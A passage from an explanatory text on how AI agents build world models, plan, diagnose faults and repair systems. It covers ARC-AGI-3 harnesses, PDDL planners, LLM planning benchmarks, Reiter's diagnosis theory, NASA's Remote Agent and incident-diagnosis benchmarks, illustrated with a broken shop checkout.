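OpenAI's explanation accounts for more of the evidence. In the notation used earlier for an agent's policy, Act(*M*(Context(*g*, *h*))), the language model *M* was the same in both runs, and the main change was in what Context passed to it. The harness preserved a world model that the language model had built. But memory cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3 per cent on easier games. The row for no reasoning is also puzzling, because there should be little private reasoning to preserve when reasoning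 is switched off. Compaction or some other difference may account for much of that result. ARC Prize did not report the effects of the two features separately.

The lower score is still useful because it measures how well a language model decides what to write down. An engineer needs a similar skill when handing over an incident. Astra's notes were often good. In one game, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers refer to coloured mechanisms and their lengths.

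An examiner could use an AutumnBench question to help find out what goes wrong in the remaining games. When Astra gets stuck on the Standard harness, the examiner could ask it to predict the next frame. A correct prediction would suggest it knows the rule but plans badly, while a wrong one would suggest it never found the rule or failed to write it down.

Critics also disagree about how exclusive the adapter is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both could be true if the features are open to all of OpenAI's customers but work only with OpenAI's models.

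Other harnesses supply much more than memory. In a variant of one public game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but in another game the model scored 0 with or without the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that scored 95.3 per cent on the public games with as much human knowledge as possible built into it, so most of the understanding was presumably the designers'. Another harness on the list provided memory and the ability to run code but scored 5.2 per cent, so those features do not guarantee success.

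A harness can also let the agent write its world model as a program. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and another to model the moving patrols, and used a third to compare its predictions with what it observed. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports a score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with basic tool calls for searching files and running scripts. The figure is self-reported, and harness designers can practise on the public games first.

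On the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra's efficiency also makes it unlikely that it won by blind search. The result does not show what Astra knew about rules it did not need to win, and AutumnBench would be a better test of that. The AutumnBench scores, however, come from language models that later models have far outperformed on ARC-AGI-3.

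### What the grid worlds leave out

ARC Prize itself says that its games have fixed, closed-ended rules and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Nothing in the games moves while the player thinks, but in the shop, customers keep arriving and some leave while the agent considers whether to restart the service.

Players can also reverse mistakes in the games by undoing a move or restarting the level, and much of what people did well on AutumnBench depended on the reset. An agent that refunds 300 customers to see what the refund command does cannot reset the shop. It would have to experiment on a copy or choose harmless experiments, and neither benchmark measures whether it would.

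The games are also short. The median attempt by a human tester at an ARC-AGI-3 game took 7.4 minutes, so the results provide little evidence about whether a world model stays accurate over days of work. Researchers usually study duration separately, with time horizons. Some games have guards or patrols, but these follow fixed rules, so the games don't test how an agent handles others who misunderstand a request or change the configuration without telling anyone.

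*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds physical detail and a second agent. Its simulator has more than 8,000 objects and about 50 scenes, such as kitchens and laboratories. The system under test sees through a camera on the head of a simulated person and can only give advice. Another language model plays the person, interprets the advice and chooses among 36 kinds of action, such as grabbing, pouring and opening.

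In one of the 120 tasks, a cook has 30 minutes, one oven and one pan to feed guests with different food allergies. The assistant has to work out which dishes are safe and in what order to make them, then adjust the plan as the cook carries it out. When the task ends, the simulator checks where the objects are and what state they are in, and the assistant passes only if every requirement is met. To check that the tasks were fair, Wang and colleagues gave the simulated person an assistant that knew the solution, and the person completed every task, compared with none when working without an assistant.

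Claude Fable 5.1 passed 41.7 per cent of tasks, the most of the twelve language models. It passed 85 per cent of tasks that required a single well-informed decision, such as choosing the cheaper of two suppliers, but only 25 per cent of planning tasks and 20 per cent of tasks that required step-by-step guidance. Claude Opus 5 passed 33.3 per cent overall. GPT-6 Astra was not tested.

These scores are not evidence that the language models failed to learn how a new world works, because the assistant knows the goal from the start and kitchens are familiar from training. Wang and colleagues trace many of the failures to perception, memory and communication. For example, an assistant may know that peanuts are dangerous to one guest and still misread the label on a jar or forget which cupboard the safe flour is in.

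## Planning a course of action

In *InteractiveWorld*, Claude Fable 5.1 did far worse on planning tasks than on tasks that needed a single decision. Planning is harder than choosing one good action because each step has to be possible when the agent reaches it, and an early step can rule out a later one.

### A delivery as a planning task

Suppose the shop has one van, which is at the garage, and one parcel, which is at the warehouse. Roads connect the garage to the warehouse and the warehouse to a customer's house. In a formal planning task, these facts are the initial state, and "the parcel is at the house" is the goal. The task also needs a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, like the hand-written rules for the checkout service:

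- **Drive.** The van must be at one end of a road. Afterwards it is at the other end and no longer at the first.
- **Load.** The van and the parcel must be in the same place. Afterwards the parcel is in the van and no longer at that place.
- **Unload.** The parcel must be in the van. Afterwards it is wherever the van is, and no longer in the van.

The shortest plan has four actions.

| Action | Van afterwards | Parcel afterwards |
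|---|---|---|
| (Start) | Garage | Warehouse |
| Drive to the warehouse | Warehouse | Warehouse |
| Load | Warehouse | In the van |
| Drive to the house | House | In the van |
| Unload | House | House |

If a state *s* is the set of facts that are currently true, an action *a* is possible when *s* contains all its preconditions, and it produces the state

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) contains the facts that stop being true and add(*a*) those that become true. A simple program can check a finished plan by applying this rule line by line. Finding a plan is much harder. With ten places and twenty parcels, each parcel can be in any of the places or in the van, which makes 10 × 11²⁰ states, or nearly 7 × 10²¹.

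### Classical planners

A classical planner avoids visiting most of these states by using a heuristic, which estimates how many actions remain. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes a heuristic for a lift and its passengers that also suits the van. The heuristic counts two actions (load and unload) for each parcel still waiting, one for each parcel in the van, and one for each other place the van still has to visit.

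The search method A* always continues from the state with the lowest sum of actions taken so far and estimated actions remaining. Suppose the garage also has a road to a petrol station.

1. Driving to the warehouse takes one action. The parcel is still waiting, which counts two, and the van has yet to visit the house, which counts one. The sum is 1 + 3 = 4.
2. Driving to the petrol station also takes one action, but the van still has to visit both the warehouse and the house. The sum is 1 + 4 = 5.
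3. The planner therefore continues from the warehouse, and may never look at what lies beyond the petrol station.

If the heuristic never overestimates the number of steps remaining, A* finds the shortest plan. Any shorter plan would have had a lower sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining, so A* would have followed it first.

Such a planner is still a narrow tool in the sense used here. It takes a description of a task, returns a plan, and stops. Engineers usually write the description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with one file for the domain (the kinds of object and action) and another for the task. The delivery domain works for one parcel or five hundred. But if the customer is out, the planner cannot produce a plan to leave the parcel with a neighbour unless someone has included neighbours in the domain.

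Writing these files takes expertise, and mistakes are easy to miss. Pereira and colleagues found one in the training data of the 2023 International Planning Competition. A task about robots that paint floor tiles listed a tile as clear even though a robot was on it, so another robot could have driven onto it.

### The dispute over language models

A language model can read a request in ordinary words, so it would remove much of this work if it could also plan. Between 2022 and 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published studies in which language models failed at simple planning tasks. A typical task was Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a benchmark from these studies, have at most five blocks and need at most sixteen steps.

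The language models did even worse when the researchers disguised the names. Renaming an action from "stack" to "xq7" does not affect a classical planner, which uses only the preconditions and effects, but it might greatly affect a language model that relies on having read about stacking blocks. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models cannot plan but can help other systems do so.

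*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) argues that newer language models have overturned this conclusion. Its experiment used 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and could not call tools, so it could not run a planner. A validation program checked every plan.

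Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added in a 2026 revision, solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and repeated the test.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
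|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
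| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that it plans better than the classical planners. It had one attempt per task, and it solved four more Transport tasks with disguised names than with ordinary ones, which suggests that chance can move a domain's score by several tasks. Using the best of the study's three classical planners for each domain would have given a total of 253 solved tasks. The classical planners were also clearly ahead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. Still, the older claim that language models fail even at simple planning tasks no longer holds for models like these.

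Memory may still help a model with new tasks, because the domains themselves are well known. Gemini's recorded reasoning shows that it often recognized disguised domains from their structure. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid in which something pushes boxes. It consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four.

With the disguise, Gemini lost a net seven tasks both in the domains it recognized and in those it didn't. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognize. Gemini did need more reasoning on disguised tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solved tasks, so its planning seems to depend more on familiar words.

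Replacing names with meaningless symbols doesn't always make language models plan worse. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs that solve any task in a domain, and the models sometimes did better with the meaningless symbols.

Even where their scores are close, the two kinds of system differ in the computing resources they need and the guarantees they provide. The classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and often finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the ordinary tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy.

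A language model may also return an invalid plan or fail to find a valid plan when one exists. A validator can catch the first error but not the second. The study accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks, which works but can waste many moves.

### Combining language models with planners

Another approach is to have a language model write the PDDL files and leave the search to a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes this approach.

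1. A language model turns a request in ordinary words into a structured list of objects, goals and constraints.
2. It writes the domain and task files from this list.
3. A classical planner looks for a plan, and a validator reports errors.
4. The language model picks a specialized prompt to correct the files, for example one for PDDL syntax or one for timing. The system may repeat the cycle up to four times.
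5. A language model translates the finished plan back into ordinary words.

This raised the 2025 models' average success on PlanBench from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent for GPT-5-mini and from 74.7 to 89.7 per cent for Gemini-2.5-flash. It helped less with scheduling, where GPT-5-mini's success at planning trips rose only from 2 to 8 per cent, though some of the reference answers were questionable because they counted a travel day as a day in both cities.

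Results for newer language models are mixed. With the planner, GPT-5.4 improved from 7 to 100 per cent on a disguised logistics task, while Gemini-3-flash scored about 97 per cent on PlanBench with or without it. GPT-5.4 alone averaged 28 per cent on PlanBench, far below the older and smaller GPT-5-mini, so an unusually weak baseline may account for part of its gain. In Sokoban, using PDDL lowered Gemini-2.5-flash's success rate from 78 to 20 per cent.

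The scores are also less certain than those of Corrêa and colleagues, because a language model judged the plans. When La Malfa and colleagues had it judge the same results three times, success rates differed by up to 12 percentage points.

The planner's guarantee covers only the task as written. If the shop's van holds ten parcels and the language model leaves out that limit, the planner may return a plan that loads twenty and still satisfies the written task. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) therefore checks separately whether a generated file is readable, whether a planner can solve it, and whether it matches the original request.

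A language model can also improve the planner itself. In *LeanPlan*, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for a given domain together with a mathematical proof that it never overestimates. A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model. The proof must establish two properties:

*h*(*s*) = 0 in every goal state, and *h*(*s*) ≤ 1 + *h*(*s*′) for every action that leads from *s* to *s*′.

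The second is that no action can lower the estimate by more than one. In the delivery example, loading a parcel lowers its count from two to one, and a drive removes at most one place from the list. If the estimate is four, reaching zero therefore takes at least four actions, so the estimate cannot be too high.

With these heuristics, the planner found shortest plans for 348 of 1,170 test tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading planner for shortest plans. Over half of the difference came from the Spanner domain, but the planner also solved 67 tasks to Scorpion's 51 across three domains that had not been public before the test. Corrêa and colleagues had described shortest plans as an area where classical planners still had a decisive advantage. Here a classical planner still does the searching, but a language model supplies the knowledge that guides it. Writing each heuristic and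 proof took about 70 minutes and cost $17.30 on average, and solving further tasks needs no language model.

### When the plan no longer fits

In all these tests, the planner sees the whole state, every action works and the goal stays the same. The shop's driver can't count on any of this, because the warehouse may have mislaid the parcel, the road may be closed, and the customer may ring to change the address.

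One way to handle uncertainty is to plan for every possibility in advance. Extensions of PDDL can describe uncertain actions and hidden facts, as *TESS* (2026) notes, but ten steps that can each succeed or fail already produce 1,024 possible histories. The alternative is to follow one plan, watch for surprises, and replan from the current state when one occurs. *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) tests this by blocking a road or adding evacuees halfway through a rescue plan. A classical planner can treat the changed situation as another planning task, but something else has to notice the change and write it into the planner's input files. An agent would be useful for this.

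*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can replan in this way. Each of its 227 tasks runs in a simulated environment with a hidden trigger, which changes the environment or disables a tool call when certain conditions hold. In one example, an agent must buy the cheapest flight, but the prices change while it works, so it must compare them again. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent passes these only if it realizes this and tells the user. For the others, a program checks the final state.

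Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing an average of 35.4 per cent of tasks over three runs. In a smaller comparison, no language model solved half the tasks, even with eight attempts at each. When the researchers removed the triggers, all four language models they compared did better, and their ranking changed. Scores in a stable environment may therefore be a poor guide to which agent will cope best with surprises.

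Agents handled some changes well, such as an expired time window or a shift in resources. They did much worse when one failure caused others, or when they had to reorder their priorities. Hui and colleagues found three common patterns in the failures:

- Agents kept following the old plan, for example by trying a blocked route again and again. The shop's restart script does much the same.
- They noticed that something had gone wrong but mistook the cause, treating a new regulation as a technical fault.
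- They made a sensible change and stopped without checking that it was enough.

Lack of practice may explain some of this. Training on corrected examples raised a small language model's score from about 11 per cent to at least 25 per cent, though its training tasks resembled those in the test. The results are also weak evidence about what the newest agents can do, because the tests date from the spring of 2026 and later language models have far outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3.

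In *STT-Arena*, a disrupted action often returns an error. Agents have more trouble when a failed action appears to have worked. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made tool calls return either an error message or plausible but wrong data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of tasks without faults, 49 per cent when a tool call failed once with an error, and about 6 per cent when it returned wrong data. A prompt that warned of possible failures raised completion to 76 per cent with errors and at least 25 per cent with wrong data. The model could evidently detect many of the faults, but did not check for them unless prompted.

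Planning is also harder when information is missing, because an agent may learn of a constraint only by breaking it. In *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an agent that suggests ironing a suit may learn that the house has no iron. After its next suggestion, it may learn that the owner is afraid of high heat. GPT-5, the best of the ten language models tested, eventually produced an acceptable plan for 68 per cent of tasks. Language models judged these plans, and nobody carried them out. The agents sometimes broke constraints they had already been told about, especially the user's preferences.

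Revised plans can be hard to judge just by reading them. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that when agents explored a website and then replanned, their new plans looked less like a person's, but the agents completed more of their subgoals.

The triggers in *STT-Arena* leave the user's goal unchanged, whereas *DynaRev* (2026) revises the goal while an agent is using a website. It finds that agents often satisfy only part of the revised task. Changed requests can also cause errors before an agent acts. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on conversations in which users replaced or withdrew earlier requests. The outdated requests continued to influence the answers, and the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the number of outdated requests increased.

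The shop's engineer might tell the agent to restore checkout, then forbid restarts until eight o'clock, then allow them one server at a time. All three instructions are still in the agent's history, but the second no longer applies. Zhang, Cao and colleagues had a system list the requirements that still applied before it answered, which raised the average score on another set of tasks from 0.367 to 0.467.

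## Diagnosing what has gone wrong

Some agents in *STT-Arena* noticed that a plan had failed but mistook the cause, so they replanned around the wrong problem. Finding the cause is difficult because different faults can produce the same symptom. The shop's log would show "payment step timed out" whether the payment company was slow, the database was slow, or the checkout service could not get a database connection.

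*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) distinguishes two approaches. One applies rules learned from experience, such as "in 90 per cent of cases, this symptom means that the payment company is at fault". The other uses a description of how the system should work to find which failures would explain its actual behaviour. Rules from experience are quicker to apply, but they would mislead the shop's engineers tonight.

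### Reasoning from a description

Reiter's theory uses a list of components and a description of how each behaves when nothing is wrong with it. A simple version for the shop has three components:

- The payment company (*P*) confirms a charge within two seconds.
- The checkout service (*S*) passes on the charge and then the order, adding no more than a second in total.
- The database (*D*) stores an order within a second of receiving it.

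If all three components are normal, every checkout finishes within four seconds. Customers are waiting thirty seconds and then seeing an error, so at least one component must be abnormal.

A diagnosis is a set of components, Δ, whose failure would remove the contradiction. Formally,

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(*c*) : *c* ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(*c*) : *c* ∉ Δ}

has to be consistent, where SD is the system description, OBS the observations, and AB(*c*) means that component *c* is abnormal. Δ also has to be minimal, which means that no smaller set contained in it would do. The agent can narrow down the candidates like this:

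1. It observes the timeouts. Each of {*P*}, {*S*} and {*D*} would explain them. So would {*P*, *S*}, but that set is not minimal.
2. It looks up the failed checkouts in the payment records and finds that the company confirmed each charge within two seconds. {*P*} no longer works, because a normal service and a normal database would then have finished the orders in time.
3. It reads the database's log and finds that the database stored every order it received within a second. That rules out {*D*} and leaves {*S*}.

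One minimal diagnosis can have more components than another. Suppose two other pages fail, one that uses the service and the payment company, and one that uses the service and the database. The first failure means *P* and *S* cannot both be normal, and the second means the same for *S* and *D*. Reiter calls {*P*, *S*} and {*S*, *D*} conflict sets, and proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one member of every conflict set. Here the diagnoses are {*S*} and {*P*, *D*}. The second is minimal even though it has two components, because removing either would leave one of the failures unexplained.

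Conflict sets save a great deal of work, since without them a system with 40 components has about a trillion subsets to check. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* that Reiter's published algorithm for finding diagnoses could miss some of them.

The answer {*S*} identifies the faulty component but not what is wrong with it. The service might have a lowered connection cap or a memory leak. To tell these faults apart, somebody would have to split the service into smaller components in the description. Like a planner with hand-written rules, the method also can't account for anything that nobody listed, such as the database cable.

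### Choosing the next test

The first observations are seldom enough to identify the cause, so a diagnostic system usually has to request further measurements one at a time (Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin, 2017). It can choose the next measurement by calculating how much uncertainty each option would leave.

Suppose that exactly one component is at fault, and that past incidents suggest a probability of 0.6 for the payment company, 0.3 for the checkout service and 0.1 for the database. The uncertainty, or entropy, is

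*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* ≈ 1.30 bits.

The agent's uncertainty would be zero if it were sure of the cause. The three tests below differ greatly in how much uncertainty they are expected to leave.

| Test | Possible results | Expected uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the error log again | The same message, whichever component is at fault | 1.30 bits |
| Measure the database's response time | Slow (10%) or normal (90%) | 0.83 bits |
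| Measure the payment company's response time | Slow (60%) or normal (40%) | 0.32 bits |

If the payment company is slow, the search is over. If it is normal, the fault is in either the service, with probability 0.75, or the database, with probability 0.25, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32 bits. An agent that starts with the payment company needs 1.4 tests on average to find the fault, while one that starts with the database needs 1.9.

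This calculation leaves out the downsides of a test. Restarting a server might be informative, but it interrupts customers, so checking the logs could be a better first step even if it reveals less. The calculation also requires a world model, because the agent has to predict what each test would show for each candidate cause. If a rare fault is missing from the model, the agent may never consider it, however well it chooses its tests.

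### Remote Agent

NASA used reasoning of this kind on a spacecraft decades before language-model agents. In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of the probe Deep Space 1, then tens of millions of kilometres from Earth. Its three main parts were a planner that turned mission goals into a schedule, an executive that carried out the schedule, and a program called Livingstone that diagnosed faults. Livingstone compared sensor readings with predictions from hand-written models of the spacecraft's components. When the two didn't match, it searched for a likely combination of component states that would explain the readings, and for a way to recover.

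The experiment began on 17 May. The next day, the ion engine failed to shut down when the plan required it, and engineers stopped the experiment. They traced the problem to a timing error in the executive. Two of its processes were waiting for each other, so neither could continue.

Remote Agent resumed control on 21 May for a shorter run, in which the engineers simulated three hardware faults. When an electronics unit appeared to fail, Remote Agent reactivated it. It recognized that a sensor was giving false readings and ignored them. When a thruster seemed to be stuck off, it switched to a steering mode that did not use that thruster.

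Livingstone could not have diagnosed the fault that halted the first run, because its models described the spacecraft's hardware and not the executive's own code. The missing cable in the shop illustrates the same limitation. Remote Agent still planned, diagnosed and recovered without a language model, but only for one spacecraft, whose components engineers had described beforehand. It would have needed entirely new models to look after a shop.

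### Language models as diagnosticians

Language-model agents can investigate a system without a formal description of it, because their training data describes many similar systems. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven language models do this on 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. The cases come from two demonstration applications, a shop called OnlineBoutique with 11 services and a booking system called TrainTicket with 41. Both run on Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts programs across several machines.

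The researchers introduced each fault into a working system, confirmed that it had the intended effects, and recorded the results of twelve kinds of diagnostic tool call. During the test, the agent chooses its own tool calls and gets the recorded results. Every agent therefore investigates the same incident, whereas in a live environment such as SREGym the same fault can be more severe in one run than in another.

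An answer counts as correct only if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault. With up to 20 steps per case, GLM-5.1 did best on OnlineBoutique, getting 78 per cent correct, and GPT-5 did best on TrainTicket, getting 68 per cent. The eleven language models averaged 59 per cent on OnlineBoutique and 49 per cent on TrainTicket. Newer systems such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were not among them.

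The agents often found the faulty component without working out what was wrong with it. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 named the right component in 86 per cent of cases but gave a completely correct answer in only 68 per cent. On TrainTicket, some agents made the opposite mistake, recognizing a database failure but blaming the service whose log contained the error, much as the shop's log could lead someone to blame the payment company.

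GPT-5 got 88 per cent of the easy TrainTicket cases right, 89 per cent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard cases involve slow networks or overloaded processors, even though every service may look healthy. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on these, with 29 per cent. The shop's fault resembles one of the easier types, exhausted database connections, which usually leaves an explicit error in a log.

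Wang and colleagues gave three language models examples of successful investigations of past incidents with similar symptoms. The models' average accuracy rose from 70 to 79 per cent on one application, OnlineBoutique, but fell from 58 to 56 per cent on the other, TrainTicket. One likely reason is that diagnosing from experience can mislead when an earlier incident had the same symptom but a different cause.

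### Does a right answer show understanding?

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had found the evidence for their answers. For each case, they listed the facts that an investigation should establish, along with the tool calls that could reveal them. Agents could gather the evidence in different ways, and extra tool calls did not count against them.

In one case, customers could not reach OnlineBoutique's shipping service. Kubernetes directs requests to running copies of a program that carry a particular label, and here the label it was looking for did not match the one on the copies. A complete investigation has to satisfy

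*M*₁ ∧ [*M*₄ ∨ (*M*₂ ∧ *M*₃)],

where *M*₁ is the fact that no copies are receiving requests, *M*₂ is the label that Kubernetes is looking for, *M*₃ is the label on the copies, and *M*₄ is a configuration file that contains both labels. The agent found *M*₁ and *M*₂. It saw that Kubernetes was looking for "shipping_service" and correctly reported a mismatch, but it never checked that the copies had the label "shippingservice". It had collected three quarters of the evidence by the benchmark's measure, but had not confirmed the mismatch.

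GPT-5 gave the right answer without complete evidence in 33.1 per cent of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4 per cent of TrainTicket cases. These cases made up nearly half of its correct answers on the OnlineBoutique application and more than 40 per cent on the TrainTicket application.

Recognizing a fault before proving it may be reasonable, since experienced engineers do it too and an underscore in the wrong place is a good clue. The list of required evidence might also be too strict, so Wang and colleagues examined 100 correct diagnoses that lacked complete evidence. In 5 of them, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the list did not include. In 73, it had stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it had guessed from evidence that fitted more than one fault.

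In another case, a TrainTicket service could not connect to its database at port 34001 (a port is a numbered entry point for network connections). The agent correctly blamed the port number in the service's configuration, but it never looked up the database's actual port, 3306. The connection would also have failed if the database had stopped. Without that evidence, the agent still had two diagnoses, in Reiter's terms, and happened to choose the right one. The benchmark also makes correct guesses easier by giving agents a list of the possible components and fault types.

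A right answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands an incident. An agent that had learned to answer "exhausted connections" whenever it saw "payment step timed out" would be right about the shop tonight but wrong on a night when the payment company failed. A better test would pair incidents that begin with the same symptom but have different causes. If the agent's answer changed with the decisive fact, its success would be harder to attribute to a memorized association.

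Collecting all the evidence does not prove understanding either. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller language model, had complete evidence but gave the wrong answer in 21.7 per cent of OnlineBoutique cases and 18.1 per cent of TrainTicket cases.

The harness greatly affects how thoroughly an agent investigates. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in several harnesses, this time with up to 50 diagnostic tool calls per case. The table compares a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls with OpenAI's Codex harness.

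| GLM-5.1 with | Correct, OnlineBoutique | Complete evidence, OnlineBoutique | Correct, TrainTicket | Complete evidence, TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 81% | 68% | 55% | 38% |
| Codex harness | 86% | 83% | 67% | 81% |

On TrainTicket, the share of cases with complete evidence more than doubled, while accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. Many of the gaps in the evidence were therefore not due to a fixed limit of the language model. The extra evidence also lets an engineer check the reasons for a change before making it to a live system.

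### How the reasoning goes wrong

Agents can also produce misleading evidence themselves. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port, got an error, and treated it as a symptom of the incident. Others took missing information as a sign that nothing was wrong, although a crashed service may write no logs.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in such mistakes. They ran six openly available language models on two sets of incidents, with 48,000 runs in total. To focus on reasoning, they converted the raw data into alerts beforehand and gave the models information about how the system's components were connected. Each model could offer three explanations.

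Even so, the best language model included the correct component and fault type among its three explanations in only 36 per cent of runs on the easier set and about 9 per cent on the harder one, compared with 6 per cent and 0.4 per cent for random guessing. Investigating step by step did not reliably help. On the easier set, the best language model did about as well when it received all the information at once and answered in a single pass.

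Riddell and colleagues identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 of the runs. Four had the clearest association with wrong answers:

- fixing on one explanation too early
- repeating steps without making progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after later evidence had contradicted it

When one of these failures was present, a correct answer was at least 45 per cent less likely. This does not prove that the failures caused the wrong answers, since a difficult incident could lead to both. Some other failures, such as relying on weak evidence, were associated with more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to give three explanations, because a language model that already had the right one would often invent poorly supported alternatives to fill the list.

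More data could also make the diagnosis worse. When the researchers withheld alerts about calls between services, accuracy often improved, apparently because these alerts were numerous and distracted the models from more useful ones. The language models in this study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The list of failures may stay relevant longer, since Wang and colleagues found several of the same ones in stronger models.

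A system can also describe the symptom and present it as the cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 reports of real incidents at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, removed the causes, and asked language models to supply them. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The predicted cause was a failure of the file upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database", which mostly restates the symptom.

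The prediction still scored well on automatic measures of text similarity because it shared many words with the correct answer. Tran and colleagues therefore checked 375 predicted causes from three language models by hand. They judged 99 (26.4 per cent) correct, and only 7 of those were precise. They did not count how many predictions merely restated the symptom.

These results are weak evidence of how well an agent would do, because the language models could not make tool calls and had only a short summary of each incident. They could not have worked out from the summary of the upload failure that somebody had changed the load balancer's configuration. The most defensible answer might have been that the evidence was insufficient, but Tran and colleagues counted such answers as incorrect. The language models gave such answers in only 16 of the 375 cases.

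## Repairing faults and correcting mistakes

Once the agent has correctly traced the shop's broken checkout to the lowered cap, it still has to choose a change, make it while customers are using the service, and check whether it worked.

### A repair in the checkout example

Unlike another restart, putting the cap back to 50 would remove the fault. So would undoing all of the day's configuration changes, but that would also bring back a wrong delivery price that somebody corrected at three o'clock. A careful repair might go like this:

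1. Choose an intervention. The agent decides to restore the cap, because this removes the fault and alters only one setting.
2. Predict the side effects. The engineer may have lowered the cap for a reason, such as a new reporting program that needs 40 connections to the same database. If the database accepts only 80 in total, checkout and the reports could now compete for them. The agent looks up the limit and finds that it is 200.
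3. Act reversibly. The agent saves a copy of the present configuration, changes the cap, and restarts one server at a time so that the others can keep taking orders.
4. Check recovery. It places a test order and watches the failure rate while traffic is still heavy. At three in the morning, checkout would work even with a cap of 5, so a check at that hour would prove little.
5. Undo the change if it failed. If customers still see errors, the agent restores the saved configuration before it tries anything else. Otherwise two changes would be in place at once, and it could not tell which of them had an effect.

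*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests the fourth step. Its 20 tasks run real open-source applications under sustained load and check that the software works again and that the agent repaired it safely.

An operator can also decide in advance which repairs an agent may make alone. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes dividing permitted actions into low-risk ones, which can be undone by well-tested methods, and high-risk ones, which may have delayed side effects or break something other programs rely on. It counts permanent configuration edits as high-risk. Restoring a value that worked that morning is safer than trying a new one, but the shop might still want an engineer to approve the change.

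Restoring a saved configuration doesn't help the customers who paid and have no order. *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes between undoing a change in the agent's own memory, a half-finished sequence of steps, and an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Of the 435 works it surveys, only 27 provide any form of rollback, and even fewer provide it for outside effects. The shop's agent can delete its own note that the payment company is down, but if it has refunded the wrong customer, it has to ask for the money back.

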